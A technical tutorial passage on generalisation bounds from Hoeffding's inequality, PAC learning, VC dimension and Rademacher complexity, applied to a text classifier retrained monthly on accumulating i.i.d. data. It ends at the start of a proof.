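# Generalisation bounds from PAC learning and Rademacher complexity when i.i.d. training data accumulate

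## Training on a growing sample, and the two gaps to be estimated

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a machine-learning model can do on new data than on its training data. Many of the classical bounds come from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, and from Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a set of models can fit random signs. Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson published a standard treatment of Rademacher complexity in 2002. Both theories express the limit as a function of the sample size, so they seem well suited to estimating how much collecting more data would help.

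Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort incoming customer messages into complaints and other mail. Each month its staff label 10,000 randomly chosen messages, add them to all the messages they labelled before, and retrain the classifier on the whole collection. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), production systems usually default to periodic retraining. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) uses the term "full-history" for retraining on everything collected so far, as opposed to a sliding window, which discards old samples. Both papers deal with drift, where the data distribution changes over time and old examples can mislead the classifier. Here, customers write the same kinds of messages in the same proportions every month, so old examples remain representative and the only reason to retrain is that a larger sample may produce a better model.

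### Notation

Each labelled message is a pair (x, y), where x is the text and y is the correct label. The pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same fixed probability distribution and no draw influences another. Pairs are added to the training set but never removed, so February's 20,000 pairs include January's 10,000, and n is the number of pairs at any given time. The hypothesis class H is the set of all models that the learning procedure could return, for instance every possible setting of the weights of a linear classifier.

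A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but some mistakes can be worse than others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000. Dividing by the larger cost puts this loss between 0 and 1 as well.

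For a model h and a sample S, two averages matter:

training error: R̂(h, S) = the average loss of h over the n pairs in S, when S is its training set

test error: R(h) = the expected loss of h on a new pair from the same distribution

The test error, also called population risk, depends on the model and the data distribution. A score on a finite test set only estimates it. Because a sample can be unrepresentative, every bound has a failure probability δ, the allowed chance that the bound is false.

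### Two meanings of "performance gap"

The generalisation gap of a model h trained on a sample S is its test error minus its training error, R(h) − R̂(h, S). The gain from new data is the test error of one model minus that of its successor, R(h₁) − R(h₂), where h₁ is trained on the earlier sample and h₂ on the larger one. Both definitions apply whether the company trains h₂ from scratch or continues from the weights of h₁ (a warm start).

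Suppose January's model has a training error of 2% and a test error of 9%, and February's has 3% and 8%. The generalisation gap shrinks from 7 points to 5, while the gain, which is the fall in test error, is 1 point. The gain equals the fall in the generalisation gap plus the fall in training error, here 2 − 1 = 1. Training error often rises as the sample grows, because the same class has more examples to fit, so the generalisation gap can shrink faster than test error falls.

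Classical theory addresses the generalisation gap, but a company deciding whether to retrain needs to estimate the gain, because that is what it gets in return for its computing and staff time. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) weighs a bound on the difference between successive models against the cost of retraining. It names PAC and Rademacher theory as ways to find that bound when i.i.d. data simply accumulate, but says in an appendix that schedules derived from such bounds would be too loose to suffice.

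Adding a bound on the generalisation gap to a model's measured training error gives an upper bound on its test error. Subtracting one model's upper bound from another's does not give an upper bound on the difference between their test errors. If the bounds are 30% for January's model and 24% for February's, test error might have fallen by 6 points, by 20, or not at all, or it might have risen. As Seldin points out, comparing two prediction rules requires an upper bound on the error of one and a lower bound on the error of the other.

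### Hoeffding's inequality and the held-out test

The simplest bound covers a model chosen before the sample is seen, such as a list of keywords that mark a complaint. Its losses Z₁, …, Zₙ on the sample are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean R(h), and their average is R̂(h, S). In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding published the standard bound on how far such an average can stray from its mean. Seldin gives the short proof in full.

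Pick any λ > 0. The event that R(h) exceeds R̂(h, S) by at least ε is the same as the event that exp(λn(R − R̂)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Therefore

P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) × E[exp(λ(R − Z₁) + … + λ(R − Zₙ))]

Because the losses are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n separate expectations, one for each example. Hoeffding's lemma caps each of them at exp(λ²/8); the 8 traces back to the fact that a variable confined to an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4. The whole right-hand side is now at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). That expression is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers an error in the other direction, and adding the two probabilities gives

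P(|R − R̂| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε yields the form that practitioners use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(h) − R̂(h, S)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.689, and the square root of 3.689/20,000 is about 0.0136. If the keyword list misfiles 800 of 10,000 messages, its test error lies between 6.6% and 9.4%, at 95% confidence. If only the upper limit is needed, ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ), which reduces the allowance to 0.0122. The 95% refers to the random draw of the sample. The test error is fixed, and the probability of drawing a sample whose interval doesn't contain it is at most 5%.

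| Examples n | Half-width at δ = 0.05 | Half-width at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0429 | 0.0852 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0269 |
| 40,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0135 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0027 |

For a given sample size, cutting the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million only roughly doubles the width of the interval, whereas halving the width at the same failure probability takes four times as much data.

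The formula ignores the variance of the losses, so it is pessimistic for accurate models. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) derives several variance-aware bounds from a common argument. One of them, Bernstein's inequality, gives a margin of about 0.0067 above an 8% error rate at n = 10,000, compared with Hoeffding's 0.0122. The improvement is largest when the sample contains no errors. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) notes that the interval can then shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.03% would make no errors on 10,000 examples about one time in twenty, so observing none puts the upper limit near 0.0003.

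Few useful models exist before the data are collected, but a company can create the same situation by holding out some examples and training on the rest. The trained model does not depend on the held-out examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, with n now the number held out, and the bound no longer depends on the size of the hypothesis class. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) stresses that a small validation error guarantees good generalisation for a neural network whatever its capacity. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists it as a limitation that the bound does not reflect differences in complexity between models, and adds that holding out examples leaves fewer for training.

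When the sample grows monthly, February's batch can test January's model before it joins the training set, but it cannot test February's model in the same way, because that model was trained on it. A clean comparison of the two has to wait for March's batch. The quantity to estimate is the average difference between the two models' losses on each message, which runs from −1 to 1. This range is twice that of a single loss, so the Hoeffding interval also doubles, to ±0.027 at n = 10,000, and confirming a gain of one percentage point would take about 74,000 fresh examples. A variance-aware bound is much tighter if the models agree on most messages. If they disagree on 5% of them, Bernstein's inequality gives an interval of about ±0.006.

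Held-out data also stop being held out once someone uses them to select a model. If the company tries a second method because it disliked the first one's score, and keeps whichever scores better, the chosen model's held-out score is biased. As Seldin points out, this is true whatever the data set is called.

### Why the formula fails on the training data

The training error is also an average over n examples, but the same formula does not apply to it. The proof requires the losses on the examples to be independent draws with mean R(h), which holds when h is fixed before the sample is drawn. A learning procedure instead chooses a model to fit the sample. Replacing one training example may change the model it returns, so the training examples can no longer be treated as new ones.

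In an example from Seldin, a learner tries to predict from a student's identity number whether the student was born on an even or an odd date. The sample consists of n random draws, with possible repeats, from 2n students, and the hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of even and odd to identity numbers. Some assignment matches the sample perfectly, so the training error is zero. At least half of the students never appear in the sample, and the model can only guess for them, so the expected test error is at least 1/4. With n = 10,000, careless use of Hoeffding's inequality would put it at no more than 0.0136.

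The example also separates the two gaps when the same sample accumulates. Because of repeats, 10,000 draws from 20,000 students leave about 61% of them unseen, and the expected test error is about 0.30. Another 10,000 draws reduce it to about 0.18, a gain of 0.12, and a third batch reduces it to about 0.11, a gain of 0.07. The training error is zero throughout, so it does not indicate the test error or how much additional draws reduce it.

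The classical remedy, called uniform convergence, is to bound the generalisation gap for every model in the class at once, so that the bound holds whichever model the procedure picks. This adds a term to the bound that grows with the richness of the class and can become very large.

### Vacuous bounds

An error rate never exceeds 1, so a theorem that limits it to 1.7 is correct but useless. Such a bound is vacuous, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines as an upper limit on the true error that is trivial and offers no practical insight. A bound below 1 can also be uninformative. In a two-class problem with equally common classes, tossing a coin achieves an error rate of 0.5, so an upper limit of 0.8 does not show that the model has learned anything.

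A vacuous bound may still shrink steadily as data arrive. A bound of 40 that falls in proportion to 1/√n drops to about 28 when the sample doubles, but neither number restricts the error rate, which cannot exceed 1. A useful bound on the gain from new data must be tighter still, because a new model cannot remove more error than the old one makes. Once a held-out test has placed January's test error below 9.4%, we know without further theory that February's batch will bring a gain of at most 9.4 points, so a bound on the gain must be below that figure to inform a decision.

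### Losing the i.i.d. property without drift

All of this assumes that the examples in the sample are i.i.d. and that new examples come from the same distribution, which Seldin states as separate assumptions. Drift is a familiar violation, but repeated messages can also break the assumptions, even if customers behave exactly as before. If every message in a set of 10,000 appeared four times, the set would hold 2,500 independent examples, and the correct half-width would be 0.027.

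A subtler failure arises when the company uses the current model to choose the next batch. Because labelling is expensive, staff may label only the messages on which the classifier is least certain, a practice called active learning. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the average loss on examples chosen this way is a biased estimate of the test error, even for a model fixed in advance. This statistical bias is distinct from overfitting bias, which comes from scoring a model on its own training data. If the labelled share of the pool stays constant, training does not converge to the best model, however large the sample grows. The paper's corrective weights remove the bias as long as every example in the pool has some chance of selection. The weights improved linear regression but could make neural networks worse, because the bias had a useful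 regularising effect there.

In other settings, the model's decisions determine which labels exist. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a small case with a fixed population. Applicants have a single feature x, equal to −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the rest, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts an applicant when θx is at least 0. Training on the whole population gives an optimal θ of 0, and the lender accepts everyone. But if the lender starts from any positive θ, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, and retraining on their records drives θ to B, the value farthest from the optimum. A held-out set of 10,000 accepted applicants would show no errors, and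 Hoeffding's inequality would put the error rate below 1.3%. That bound is correct for accepted applicants, but the model is wrong about 90% of all applicants.

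## PAC learning: bounds from the size of the model class

The term that uniform convergence adds to a bound depends on the size of the hypothesis class. The theory of this dependence began with a definition of learning.

### Valiant's definition

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) studied programs that learn a logical rule from examples instead of being given it by a programmer. The learner receives random cases that satisfy the rule, may be able to ask an oracle about other cases, and must return its own rule. One adjustable number sets both the accuracy and the confidence required. If it is 100, then with probability at least 99% the returned rule must miss at most 1% of the cases that satisfy the true rule, weighted by how often they occur, and must never accept a case that the true rule rejects. The running time may grow at most polynomially with this number and the size of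 the problem. The guarantee must hold for every rule in the class and every distribution of cases.

Valiant's example of an urn makes it plausible that a guarantee can hold for every distribution. The urn holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. As long as the types not yet drawn make up at least 1% of the marbles, each draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a new type, and a new type can appear only S times. Valiant proved that after 200 × (S + ln 100) draws, the types not yet drawn make up less than 1% of the marbles, with probability at least 99%. For 50 types that is about 10,900 draws, whatever the proportions.

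Modern treatments use two numbers, ε for the error and δ for the failure probability, and count mistakes in both directions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call a class H PAC learnable if there are a procedure A and a function n(ε, δ) with the following property. For every distribution under which some model in H makes no errors, a sample S of at least n(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples gives

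P( R(A(S)) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

"Approximately correct" means a test error of at most ε, and "probably" means with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity of the class is the smallest sample size n(ε, δ) that guarantees this. It may depend on the class but not on the distribution.

The assumption of a perfect model, called realisability, rarely holds in practice. Two customers can send the same words, one as a complaint and the other as a joke. Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption and asks only for a small excess risk:

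P( R(A(S)) ≤ min R(h) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the minimum runs over all h in H. Neither formula contains Valiant's limit on running time. A sample can hold enough information to identify a good model that no fast algorithm can find, and Valiant cited cryptography as evidence that small circuits in general pose this problem.

### From one model to many

Suppose that H contains a finite number of models, |H|. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality in its one-sided form is

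P( R(h) − R̂(h, S) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The union bound extends this to the whole class: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P( R(h) − R̂(h, S) ≥ ε for some h in H ) ≤ |H| exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(1/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

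R(h) − R̂(h, S) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The bound applies to whichever model training produces, even if the optimiser stops early or finds a poor one. For a single model it reduces to Hoeffding's bound, and it grows slowly with the size of the class because it depends on the logarithm of |H|. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.0122 for one keyword list, 0.0222 for a class of 1,000 lists and 0.0290 for a class of a million.

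The formula also corrects for the bias that arises when a company compares several methods and picks the one with the best held-out score. If staff train 20 classifiers and score them on the same 10,000 held-out messages, they form a finite class that does not depend on the held-out data. The allowance is 0.0173, so with 95% confidence the best-scoring classifier's test error is at most its held-out error plus 1.73 percentage points. This bound does not cover a twenty-first classifier designed in response to the scores.

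The union bound is loose when the events overlap. Two classifiers that disagree on one message in a million will almost always be wrong about the same samples, but the bound adds both failure probabilities in full.

### Excess risk and the gain from new data

Let h* be the best model in the class and ĥ the model with the lowest training error, which learning theorists call the empirical risk minimiser. If training and test error differ by at most ε for every model, then

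R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ, S) + ε ≤ R̂(h*, S) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because no model in the class has a lower training error than ĥ. The excess risk is therefore at most 2ε.

This leads to a bound on the gain from new data, which we could not get by subtracting one upper bound from another. A retrained model from the same class cannot have a lower test error than h*, so the gain is at most the excess risk of the model it replaces. Retraining can also increase the test error, but by at most the excess risk of the new model.

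### The faster rate for models with no training errors

Suppose that a model has a test error above ε. The probability that it labels one random example correctly is below 1 − ε, and the probability that it labels n of them correctly is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such model has a perfect record on the sample is at most |H| exp(−εn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model with zero training error satisfies

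R(h) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

As in a held-out test without errors, the allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. A model with test error ε usually makes a mistake within a few multiples of 1/ε examples, and one mistake is enough to rule out a perfect record. Telling an error rate of 10% from one of 11% is harder, because the difference has to stand out from the random variation of an average, which shrinks only as 1/√n. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, note that when the training error is small but not zero, intermediate bounds also reduce the number of examples needed.

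### The finite-class bound month by month

A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of a message's features with a threshold. With ten features it has 11 parameters, and if the computer stores each one in 32 bits, the class contains at most 2³⁵² models, or about 10¹⁰⁶. The natural logarithm of 2³⁵² is only about 244. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Examples n | 11 parameters, any training error | 11 parameters, zero training error | 1 million parameters, any training error |
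|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.025 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.0025 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.00025 | 3.3 |

At 10,000 messages a month, the small classifier's bound is 11 percentage points in January and 3.5 in October. A classifier with a million parameters needs about 11 million examples before its bound drops below 100 points, and about 1.1 billion before it reaches 10 points. The company would need more than 9,000 years to collect 1.1 billion examples.

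Even the small classifier's bound is too loose to show whether retraining would help. If January's model has the lowest training error in its class, its excess risk is at most about 0.125, the sum of 0.111 for the uniform bound and 0.014 for h*, which is fixed in advance. Retraining can then lower test error by at most 12.5 points, a weaker limit than the 9.4 points from January's held-out test. February's model has a corresponding limit of 0.088, so test error might also rise by as much as 8.8 points.

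Another weakness of counting bits, as *Understanding Machine Learning* points out, is that the result depends on how the machine stores numbers. With 64 bits per parameter, the bound at n = 10,000 rises from 0.111 to 0.157, although the extra digits hardly affect any prediction. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits lowers the bound to 0.057, provided the company deploys the rounded model. Compression bounds build on this observation.

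### VC dimension

If the weights are exact real numbers, a class of linear classifiers is infinite, so ln|H| has no finite value. But many of these classifiers make identical predictions on any given sample. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to count only the distinct sets of predictions.

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. In the simplest case, the class consists of the rules "complaint if x is below a", where x is a single feature and a is any threshold. These rules can give one message either label, but given two messages with different values of x, they cannot label the lower one "other" and the higher one "complaint", so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the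 middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4, and linear classifiers with k features have VC dimension k + 1, so the classifier in the table has VC dimension 11.

In each of these cases the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but this is not true in general. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of a class built from sin(θx), which has a single parameter θ but infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, the VC dimension depends on both the number of weights and the architecture.

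Sauer's lemma, which Norbert Sauer, Saharon Shelah and Micha Perles each discovered, turns the VC dimension into a count. A class with VC dimension d can label n points in at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ

different ways, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n and the inequality holds for n > d + 1. Below the VC dimension the count can double with every added point, but above it the growth is only polynomial. Thresholds label n distinct points in n + 1 ways, exactly the lemma's sum for d = 1. For d = 11 and n = 10,000 the limit is about 10³⁷, compared with about 10³⁰¹⁰ conceivable labellings.

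We cannot directly replace |H| with this count in the union bound, because two classifiers that agree on the sample may have different test errors. The standard proof avoids this problem by introducing an imaginary second sample.

1. Draw n more examples. If some model's test error differs from its training error by more than ε, its error on the second sample will probably differ from its training error by more than ε/2. The probability of the first event is at most twice that of the second, as long as nε² is at least 2.
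2. On the 2n examples together, the class produces at most (2en/d)ᵈ labellings, so the union bound has only that many cases to cover.
3. Since all the examples come from one distribution, swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample changes no probabilities. For one fixed labelling, the difference between the two error rates is then an average of n terms with random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a difference above ε/2 to 2 exp(−nε²/8).

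Multiplying these factors and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(h) − R̂(h, S)| ≤ √( 8 (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n ) for every h in H

For d = 11 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.76, 0.28 and 0.10 at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, more than twice the values from counting 32-bit parameters. At n = 10,000 the logarithmic term is 98 instead of 247, but the factor in front of it is 8 instead of 1/2. At that sample size, parameter counting gives the smaller bound unless each parameter takes up more than about 205 bits. The VC bound is more general. Blumer and colleagues consider linear classifiers over k yes/no features, and show that there are at least 2^(k(k − 1)/2) such classifiers. With 1,000 features that is 2⁴⁹⁹⁵⁰⁰ distinct functions, yet the VC dimension is at most 1,001.

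### Finite VC dimension and learnability

Blumer and colleagues combined Valiant's definition with the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to prove that, excluding trivial cases and under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *Understanding Machine Learning* extends this result for two-class problems with the zero-one loss, showing that finite VC dimension, uniform convergence, PAC learnability, agnostic PAC learnability and the success of training-error minimisation are all equivalent. The equivalence fails for some other learning problems, where learning can succeed without uniform convergence.

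Blumer and colleagues proved that if some model in the class is perfect, any procedure that returns a model with no training errors has test error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once n is at least the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

A direct argument about a particular class can give a much better bound. One example is the concept of a man of medium build, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner is not given these limits. It receives the weight, height and classification of randomly chosen men, and returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the medium ones. That rectangle always lies inside the true one, so errors occur only in the region between them. Suppose four strips along the inside edges of the true rectangle each have probability ε/4. If every strip contains at least one example, the total error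 is at most ε. The probability that a given strip contains none of the n examples is at most exp(−nε/4), so by a union bound over the four strips, (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For ε = δ = 0.05, that comes to 351 men, whatever the distribution of heights and weights. The general theorem with d = 4 gives about 5,100, nearly fifteen times as many.

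### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem extends the lesson of Seldin's student numbers to all learning procedures. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a version in which, for any procedure and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible inputs, some distribution has a perfect classifier but the procedure's test error on it is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof takes 2n inputs, all equally likely, and considers all 2²ⁿ ways of labelling them. A sample of n examples leaves at least n inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so the procedure returns the same model for both and is wrong about that input for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, it errs on half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter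 of all inputs. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, so its expected test error is at least 1/4. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, an average of 1/4 requires a rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

A class that shatters 2n points contains every labelling of those points, so no procedure can reliably learn it from n examples. If the VC dimension is infinite, this holds for every n, and the class is not learnable.

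Restricting the class avoids this problem, but the finite-class bound gives no reason to prefer one class over another of the same size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. The training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these data, but the first predicts f(0) = 0 and the second predicts f(0) = 9. The first is one of the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second is one of the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, so the bound is the same for both classes. If we choose one class and the true function is in the other, then with enough data the generalisation gap will still be small, but the training error will be high.

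Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience with similar problems cannot be the ultimate justification for choosing a model class, because learning which class suits new problems is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They propose preferring functions with short descriptions, an idea that returns in PAC-Bayes bounds. For the company, the practical consequence is simply that the theory takes the class as given, and only data can show whether a linear classifier suits customer messages.

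### Lower bounds and the worst distribution

A lower bound on sample complexity is a number of examples below which every learning procedure fails on some distribution. Suppose two models in the class disagree only about one kind of message, which makes up a share ε of the total. If the sample contains no messages of that kind, the data can't distinguish the two models. Blumer and colleagues derive from this that any procedure needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, or about 297 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Another lower bound depends on the VC dimension d. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, quotes a bound of (d − 1)/(32ε), which Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989 for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100.

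The upper and lower bounds therefore match up to constants and a logarithmic factor, but their values can be far apart. For d = 11, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bounds give about 42 examples and the upper bound of Blumer and colleagues gives about 6,200.

When no model in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² even for the best procedure, so a better proof could not improve the 1/√n rate. For example, if a kind of message is a complaint either 51% or 49% of the time, the majority label identifies the right case with 95% probability only after about 6,800 such messages. If the percentages are half as far from 50%, it takes four times as many.

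These lower bounds concern the worst distribution, which can differ at every sample size, whereas accumulating data come from one distribution as n grows. Seldin's student example illustrates the difference. With 20,000 students, the class of all assignments has VC dimension 20,000, and the natural logarithm of its size is 13,863. The training error is always zero, so the faster finite-class bound applies.

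| Draws n | Expected test error | Finite-class bound (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 20,000 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.0034 | 0.139 |
| 110,000 | 0.0020 | 0.126 |

The bound falls as 1/n, but the test error falls exponentially because every student eventually appears in the data. After 100,000 draws the bound is about 40 times too high. Over the next 10,000 draws it falls by 0.013, nearly ten times the actual gain of 0.0013. Still, the bound is not far from the best possible for this class. Hanneke quotes a lower bound which implies that, for any procedure, there is a distribution on which the error after 100,000 draws exceeds 0.006 with a probability of more than 1%. Such a distribution puts most of its weight on one student and spreads the rest thinly over the others, so that many of them remain unseen. The equal probabilities in Seldin's example are easier at this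 sample size, but even an optimal worst-case bound is no lower for them, because it must also hold for the harder distributions.

### Optimal learners

For decades, a gap remained in the realisable case between the guarantee for training-error minimisation, which is proportional to (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n, and the lower bound, which lacks the factor ln(n/d). This factor is about 7 for d = 11 and n = 10,000. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that it was hard to remove because, for some classes, no procedure that returns a member of the class can avoid it. For those classes, an optimal procedure has to return something outside the class, such as a majority vote of several members.

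Hans Simon nearly removed the factor in 2015 with a majority vote of classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. Hanneke then removed it completely. His algorithm builds many overlapping subsamples by a recursive rule, trains a classifier with no training errors on each, and takes a vote. This settled the sample complexity at (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant.

The algorithm had little practical use, partly because it needs many subsamples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, an ordinary method, is just as good in this sense. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a vote. A logarithmically growing number of resamples is enough.

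An even simpler candidate splits the data into three equal parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and because they learn from independent data, their mistakes rarely coincide. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) proved that the expected error is optimal, which no single training-error minimiser can achieve in general, and conjectured that the high-probability guarantee is optimal too. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved the conjecture. *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) proves an optimal bound on the expected error of a randomised vote of five classifiers by measuring how much the learner's outputs reveal about which examples it trained on.

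All of these proofs start from classifiers that fit their data perfectly. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from leave-one-out error, which is measured by removing each of n examples in turn, training on the rest, and counting the mistakes on the removed ones. Of these approaches, it is the closest to a growing training set. For a class with VC dimension d, an older method called the one-inclusion graph algorithm makes at most d such mistakes in total, so its expected test error after t examples is about d/t.

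They then train a model on the first t examples for each t from n/4 to n − 1, so that every new example tests the current model before joining its training set. Adding up d/t from the very first example would give about d ln n mistakes, and the logarithm would return. Over the last three quarters of the data the sum is only about 1.4d. The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average test error of these models is at most

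4.82 × (d + ln(2/δ)) / n

A majority vote errs only where at least half of the models err, so its test error is at most twice the models' average test error, which gives a factor of 9.64. The theorem bounds only the average error over a whole run of retrainings, not the last model's error or the improvement between two consecutive models.

The guarantees have very different constants. For the linear classifier with d = 11, if a perfect model exists, they require the following numbers of examples for a test error of 10% with δ = 0.05.

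| Procedure and source of the guarantee | Examples required |
|---|---|
| Vote over growing prefixes (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues) | about 1,400 |
| Any model with no training errors, counting 32-bit parameters | about 2,500 |
| Any model with no training errors, using VC dimension (Blumer and colleagues) | about 6,200 |
| Majority of three (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy) | about 1.4 billion |

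Majority-of-three has the best possible rate but a proven constant of 10 million. Nobody expects the method to need 1.4 billion examples, because the constant comes from a short proof meant to establish the rate. The vote over prefixes is impractical because its graph has a point for every labelling that the class can produce on the sample, which may be around 10³⁷ for 10,000 messages.

None of this removes the 1/√n rate when the class contains no perfect model. In that case, plain training-error minimisation achieves the optimal worst-case sample complexity, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² up to a constant. Ben-David and colleagues study whether fewer examples are enough when every input has one correct label, as when careful staff label messages consistently but no linear classifier reproduces all the labels. The answer depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two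 of its models disagree. If K is finite, a procedure that minimises training error and also memorises the labels it has seen needs a number of examples that grows only as 1/ε, with a factor of K to the power 1/3 where earlier work had K. If K is infinite, as it is for linear classifiers over real-valued features, some distributions still require on the order of 1/ε² examples.

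## Rademacher complexity: bounds from the ability to fit random signs

Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on a sample as well as on the class. It measures how closely the best model in the class can match labels assigned by coin toss instead of the correct ones. Any match is accidental, so a class that matches these labels well could also match chance patterns in the real labels. A low training error is then weak evidence of a low test error.

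### Definition and an example with three messages

Let F be a set of functions that assign a number to each example. To bound the generalisation gap, F contains the loss function of each model in H. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on a sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) is

Rad_S(F) = E[ sup (1/n)(σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)) ]

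where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all f in F and the expectation is over the signs. The expected Rademacher complexity Radₙ(F) is the average of Rad_S(F) over random samples of size n. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, used a slightly different definition, with an absolute value inside the supremum and a factor of 2 in front, so the constants in their theorems differ from those below.

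The rules "complaint if x is below a" from the discussion of VC dimension give a small example, with +1 for a complaint and −1 for other mail. On three messages with increasing values of x, the rules can produce only the labels (−, −, −), (+, −, −), (+, +, −) and (+, +, +). Of the eight equally likely sign patterns, these four match a rule exactly and score 1. For each of the other four, such as (+, −, +), the best rule agrees with two of the three signs and scores (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The complexity is the average of the eight scores, 2/3. With four messages it is 19/32, or about 0.59, and with 10,000 it is about 0.016.

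A single rule has complexity 0, because random signs agree with it as often as they disagree. A class that can produce all eight patterns has complexity 1.

These figures are for the predictions. The zero-one loss equals (1 − yf(x))/2, where y is the correct label. The constant 1/2 averages to zero when multiplied by random signs, and multiplying a random sign by y gives another random sign, so the complexity of the losses is half that of the predictions. It is 1/3 for the three messages and at most 1/2 for any class.

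### The proof of the standard bound

Let Φ(S) be the supremum of R(h) − R̂(h, S) over H, the largest generalisation gap of any model in the class. The first three steps of the proof bound the mean of Φ, and the fourth shows that Φ rarely rises far above its mean.

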